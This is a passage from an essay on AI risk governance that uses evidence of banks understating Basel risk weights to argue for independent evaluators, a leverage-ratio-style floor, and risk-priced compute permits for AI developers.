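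Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using a risk limit to set a capability limit. A company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a biological attack by more than a certain amount, then work out what level of biological skill would exceed that limit, and test the model for that skill. American regulators similarly use core damage to stand in for deaths, though the link between a damaged core and a death is much better understood than the link between a test score and an attack.

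Someone still has to choose the risk limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society never accepted a level of risk for AI, and that AI's promoters have used arms-race logic instead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks at how several industries set their limits and finds no method that suits all of them.

### How banks lowered their own risk weights

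Bank regulators have spent decades working with a proxy that they know is imperfect. They require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The basic rule is:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8 percent

A €100 million loan with a weight of 100 percent requires €8 million of capital, and one with a weight of 50 percent requires €4 million. Basel I, the first set of international rules, gave almost all company loans the same weight, so a bank had to hold as much capital against a loan to a safe company as against an equal loan to a shaky one. From 2007, Basel II let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's probability of default and calculate the weight from that.

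*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the introduction of the models in Germany. Regulators approved them gradually, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it needed. Banks reported default probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimate affected their capital requirements. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. With a 15 percent reduction, a bank with €4 million of capital and loans weighted at 50 percent could lend about €118 million instead of €100 million.

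The banks charged higher interest on loans covered by the new models, which suggests they saw these loans as riskier than they reported. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 percent more. Banks that were short of capital tended to report lower risks.

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, examined 115 banks in 21 countries and found that average risk weights fell once regulators had approved a bank's models. They also concluded that better measurement could not fully explain the fall. But Finadium's *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* presents a banking industry study that looked for signs of gaming in the adjustments banks made to their models and found none. Both findings could be right. Behn and colleagues found that banks did not mark down the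 risk of existing loans when the rules changed. The worst underestimates were for loans made afterwards, so a search for suspicious adjustments could miss them.

Risk weights meet the six conditions less well than ODP tonnes do. They put very different loans on one scale, and supervisors can trace each weight to a borrower. But the total can be misleading, because many borrowers default together in a recession, and a big bank's failure does more harm than a small one's.

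Regulators kept the weights and added a cruder check, the leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's assets regardless of risk. A bank with €100 billion of assets and an average weight of 25 percent needs €2 billion under the weighted rule but €3 billion under the leverage ratio. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights: evidence from 2007-10* finds that, for banks under Basel II, the leverage ratio predicted failures better than the weighted ratio when a crisis was likely, but worse when one was unlikely. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes later plans to stop banks from using their own models for some kinds of risk.

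Christoph thinks AI can copy this approach, with the risk multipliers in his compute permits serving as risk weights. He accepts that developers would try to game them, but argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. The German evidence supports his choice of independent evaluators over developers. A regulator could also copy the leverage ratio by setting a minimum number of permits for each unit of compute, however safe a developer appears.

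The method researchers used to catch the banks would be harder to apply to AI. Behn and colleagues could compare predicted default rates with actual ones because companies default every year. A regulator could make a similar comparison for AI-assisted fraud, which is common enough to show whether models with low multipliers cause less of it. But if an evaluator underestimated the chance of a catastrophe by 76 percent, there would be no record of past catastrophes to reveal the mistake.
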